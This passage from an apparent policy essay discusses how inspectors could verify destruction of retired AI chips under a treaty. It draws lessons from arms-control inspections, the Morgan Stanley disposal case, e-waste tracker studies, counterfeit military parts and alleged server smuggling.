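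If Iran had destroyed the 13,000 centrifuges, it would have had to build replacements after the deal failed. A chip agreement should limit the reserve to enough spare chips to cover a few months of expected failures and require the rest to be shredded. It should also require duplicate records to be kept outside the country, since the last verified count may be all inspectors have if their cameras are switched off.

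### Whose inspectors

American and Soviet officials inspected each other's missiles, while international organisations inspected the chemicals and centrifuges. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari show that this pattern is common, using an Uppsala University database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. In treaties between two countries, the parties inspected each other 95 per cent of the time. In treaties with more members, 47.4 per cent of the mechanisms used inspectors from an international organisation, about ten times the rate for two-country treaties.

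Andersson Sundén and colleagues argue that two governments can arrange to visit each other, but hundreds of such arrangements among many governments would be hard to coordinate. A neutral organisation's findings are also harder to dismiss as politically motivated. They conclude that an AI treaty with many members would need its own inspectorate, modelled on the OPCW. The case for a new body rests mainly on these practical reasons, because the percentages show what negotiators chose rather than what worked best, and more than half of the multilateral mechanisms did not use institutional inspectors.

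The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues falls between the two types. Many countries could join, but the United States and China would lead it, and neither is likely to rely entirely on an international body to check the other. A mixed system seems best for destroying chips. International staff could run the tests and cameras every day, and an American and a Chinese representative could both sign the record for each batch, as the American and Soviet sides did under the INF Treaty.

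International inspectors also use remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as governments that inspect each other. By contrast, all ten clauses in the database that protect satellites and other national intelligence methods from interference come from two-country treaties, as do all seven bans on concealment. A chip agreement with many members would do well to include both kinds of clause. Its ban on concealment could cover removing serial numbers and moving retired chips at night to avoid notice.

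Andersson Sundén and colleagues see three problems with applying this history to AI. The same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon, so inspectors may have to judge what a system can do. AI engineers can earn $500,000 to $3 million a year, compared with $80,000 to $130,000 for an inspector at the IAEA or the OPCW. AI changes every 6 to 24 months, while the chemical inspection rules of 1997 still largely work.

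All three problems are much smaller for destruction than for monitoring chips in use. Inspectors don't have to determine what a destroyed chip was used for. They need to count chips, run prepared tests and notice swaps, which technicians can learn to do, so the work doesn't require specialists who could earn a million dollars a year elsewhere. The rules would have to change when manufacturers changed their chip packaging, but not each time a developer released a better AI model.

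Andersson Sundén and colleagues also found that governments have tended not to request formal "challenge" inspections, which investigate a suspected violation, when the suspect has a powerful ally. They therefore want unusual computing activity to trigger an inspection automatically. Chip accounts offer an even simpler trigger, since a serial number that appears in two places, or a crate that arrives with fewer chips than recorded, can prompt an inspection without any government making an accusation.

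### Certificates without witnesses

Commercial disposal usually takes place without an adversary watching. The owner pays a contractor to take equipment away and receives a certificate in return. That certificate can prove very little, as the bank Morgan Stanley learned when its wealth-management business closed two data centres in 2016. *In the Matter of Morgan Stanley Smith Barney LLC* (2022), an order from the SEC, the American financial regulator, describes what happened. The bank settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

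The bank hired a removals company with no experience of destroying data. At first the company passed the equipment to a specialist, which wiped or destroyed it and recorded each item in a database that the bank could consult but never did. The removals company soon dropped the specialist and began selling unwiped equipment to another firm, while still charging the bank for wiping it. In all, it sold about 4,900 items.

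The second firm supplied "certificates of indemnification", which recorded only that it had taken possession of the equipment and the risk. The removals company forwarded these to the bank as certificates of destruction, and the bank did not review them. The bank found out in October 2017, when a man in Oklahoma wrote that he had bought some of the hard drives in an online auction and could read the bank's data. Most of the drives are still missing.

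The bank had sensible rules for its backup tapes. The rules required contractors to destroy the tapes within 24 hours of receiving them, the bank to check random samples, and each destruction certificate to state the method. None of the 40,000 tapes that the removals company handled met those standards. For 8,000 of them, the only evidence of destruction was an email sent 18 months later that quoted a different lot number.

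Records also failed to match in one case without any dishonesty. A certificate for 61 servers listed serial numbers that differed from the bank's records because each hard drive had more than one number and the two companies had written down different ones. The drives no longer existed, so the bank had to ask the manufacturers to help confirm that they were the right ones. A chip register should therefore specify which identifier to record.

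The case cost the bank a $35 million SEC penalty, a $60 million Treasury Department fine and a $68.2 million settlement with customers, according to Resource Recycling (2022). The bank wanted its equipment wiped and had strong reasons to check. The owner of a retired AI chip may be happy for it to survive, so a certificate from the owner's own contractor deserves even less trust.

### Trackers in the rubbish

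The Basel Action Network, a Seattle group that campaigns against dumping electronic waste in poor countries, found a way to check recyclers without their cooperation. It hid GPS trackers in old monitors and printers and handed them in around the United States. Hopson and Puckett (2016), in *Scam Recycling*, reported where 205 of them went:

| Delivered to | Trackers | Share that left the country |
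|---|---|---|
| Recyclers | 152 | 40% |
| Charities and shops | 53 | 15% |
| All | 205 | 34% |

Most of the exported devices went to Hong Kong, where the trackers led investigators to 48 different scrapyards. At least 18 of the 72 companies in the export chains that had websites strongly claimed to handle such waste only within the United States.

Certification did not guarantee that devices stayed in the country either. Hopson and Puckett identified 27 companies as the last to hold a device before it left. Nine of them were certified under a scheme called R2 and one under e-Stewards. The Basel Action Network founded e-Stewards, so it has an interest in that comparison.

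The recycling industry disputes that exports are so common. OPB's *The Circuit* cites a 2013 survey in which recyclers reported that only 0.13 per cent of all used electronics collected in the United States went abroad for dismantling. The 34 per cent is a poor estimate for electronics in general, because the trackers were in three kinds of hazardous equipment that are expensive to recycle properly. But the survey relied on recyclers to report their own exports, and some of them were lying.

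The owners of Total Reclaim, the largest electronics recycler in the American Northwest, publicly pledged not to export hazardous waste to developing countries. But between 2008 and 2015 they secretly sent at least 8.3 million pounds of monitors containing mercury to Hong Kong. They falsified documents and hid monitors at an undisclosed site to deceive customers and auditors. After the trackers exposed them in 2014, they altered hundreds of shipping records. A judge sentenced each man to 28 months in prison, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Owners of Northwest’s Largest Electronics Recycling Firm Sentenced to Prison*.

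Disposing of the monitors properly would have cost about $2.6 million. At the used price of $1,900 each, that is the value of fewer than 1,400 A100s, or about a seventh of the cluster on eBay. The fraud took seven years and thousands of tonnes of monitors, but someone stealing A100s could make the same money from a few lorry loads.

The trade in discarded electronics is still very large. Basel Action Network's *Following the Smoke* (2025) alleges that ten American brokers were helping to send electronic waste to Asia. They exported more than 10,000 containers worth over $1 billion between January 2023 and February 2025, according to Eco-Business' *US e-waste exports to Asia may exceed US$1 billion, new report finds*. That averages about $100,000 a container. A container of forty A100 servers would hold chips worth about $600,000 but look much the same from outside.

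Inspectors could test a shredding plant by hiding trackers in a few servers that look like all the others. Any tracker that transmitted from somewhere else would expose a diversion. If the plant diverted 40 per cent of what it received, inspectors using five trackers would have a 92 per cent chance of detecting it. If it diverted 1 per cent, they would need about 300 trackers for a 95 per cent chance. Metal cases can block the signal, and a thief who removed only the processors would leave the tracker behind. Governments would also have to agree to the trackers in advance, since hiding transmitters in another country's computers would otherwise look like spying.

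### Scrap as raw material

Old electronics can also return to the market as new parts. In 2011 and 2012, the US Senate's Armed Services Committee investigated counterfeit components in military equipment. Defence contractors and testing companies reported 1,800 suspected cases over two years, involving about a million parts. The committee's chairman told a hearing in November 2011 that investigators had traced roughly 100 of the cases, more than 70 per cent of them to China. The hearing record, *The Committee's Investigation into Counterfeit Electronic Parts in the Department of Defense* (2012), also explains how the counterfeiters worked.

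Much of the counterfeiters' material was electronic waste from the United States and elsewhere. Workers took the boards apart by hand, washed the parts, sometimes in rivers, and sanded off the markings. They coated the tops to hide the scratches and printed new markings, often for a newer or better part. In one case, a Massachusetts company sent 72 pounds of surplus parts to a recycler as scrap. The recycler also sold components, and it sold some of the transistors as new because they seemed to be in their original packaging. Those transistors ended up in night-vision equipment for a Navy helicopter.

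The GAO's *DOD Supply Chain* (2012) describes a test of the online market in which vendors supplied 16 parts, none of them legitimate. Some vendors sold parts under part numbers that investigators had invented.

These counterfeiters wanted old parts to pass for new ones. The same workshop could make scrap pass for working chips, which someone cheating on chip accounts might want. The transistors also show why a destruction plant should not trade in components, because a business that makes money selling parts has a reason to decide that some are worth saving. The plant should earn a fixed fee for destroying chips, and a different company should handle any approved salvage.

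The closest case involving AI hardware is the alleged smuggling scheme in which dummy servers stood in for real ones. Fortune (2026) identified the manufacturer as Supermicro. Prosecutors say servers worth at least $510 million went to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone. One of the accused was a co-founder and board member of the manufacturer, and another ran its Taiwan office. The U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, says they helped prepare false documents to get the sales past the company's compliance staff.

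If the allegations are true, people inside a manufacturer can falsify its sales records. Inspectors who compare a list of retired chips only with those records would then be checking one false document against another. They would also need figures from companies the manufacturer does not control, such as the factory that made the dies and the suppliers of the memory.
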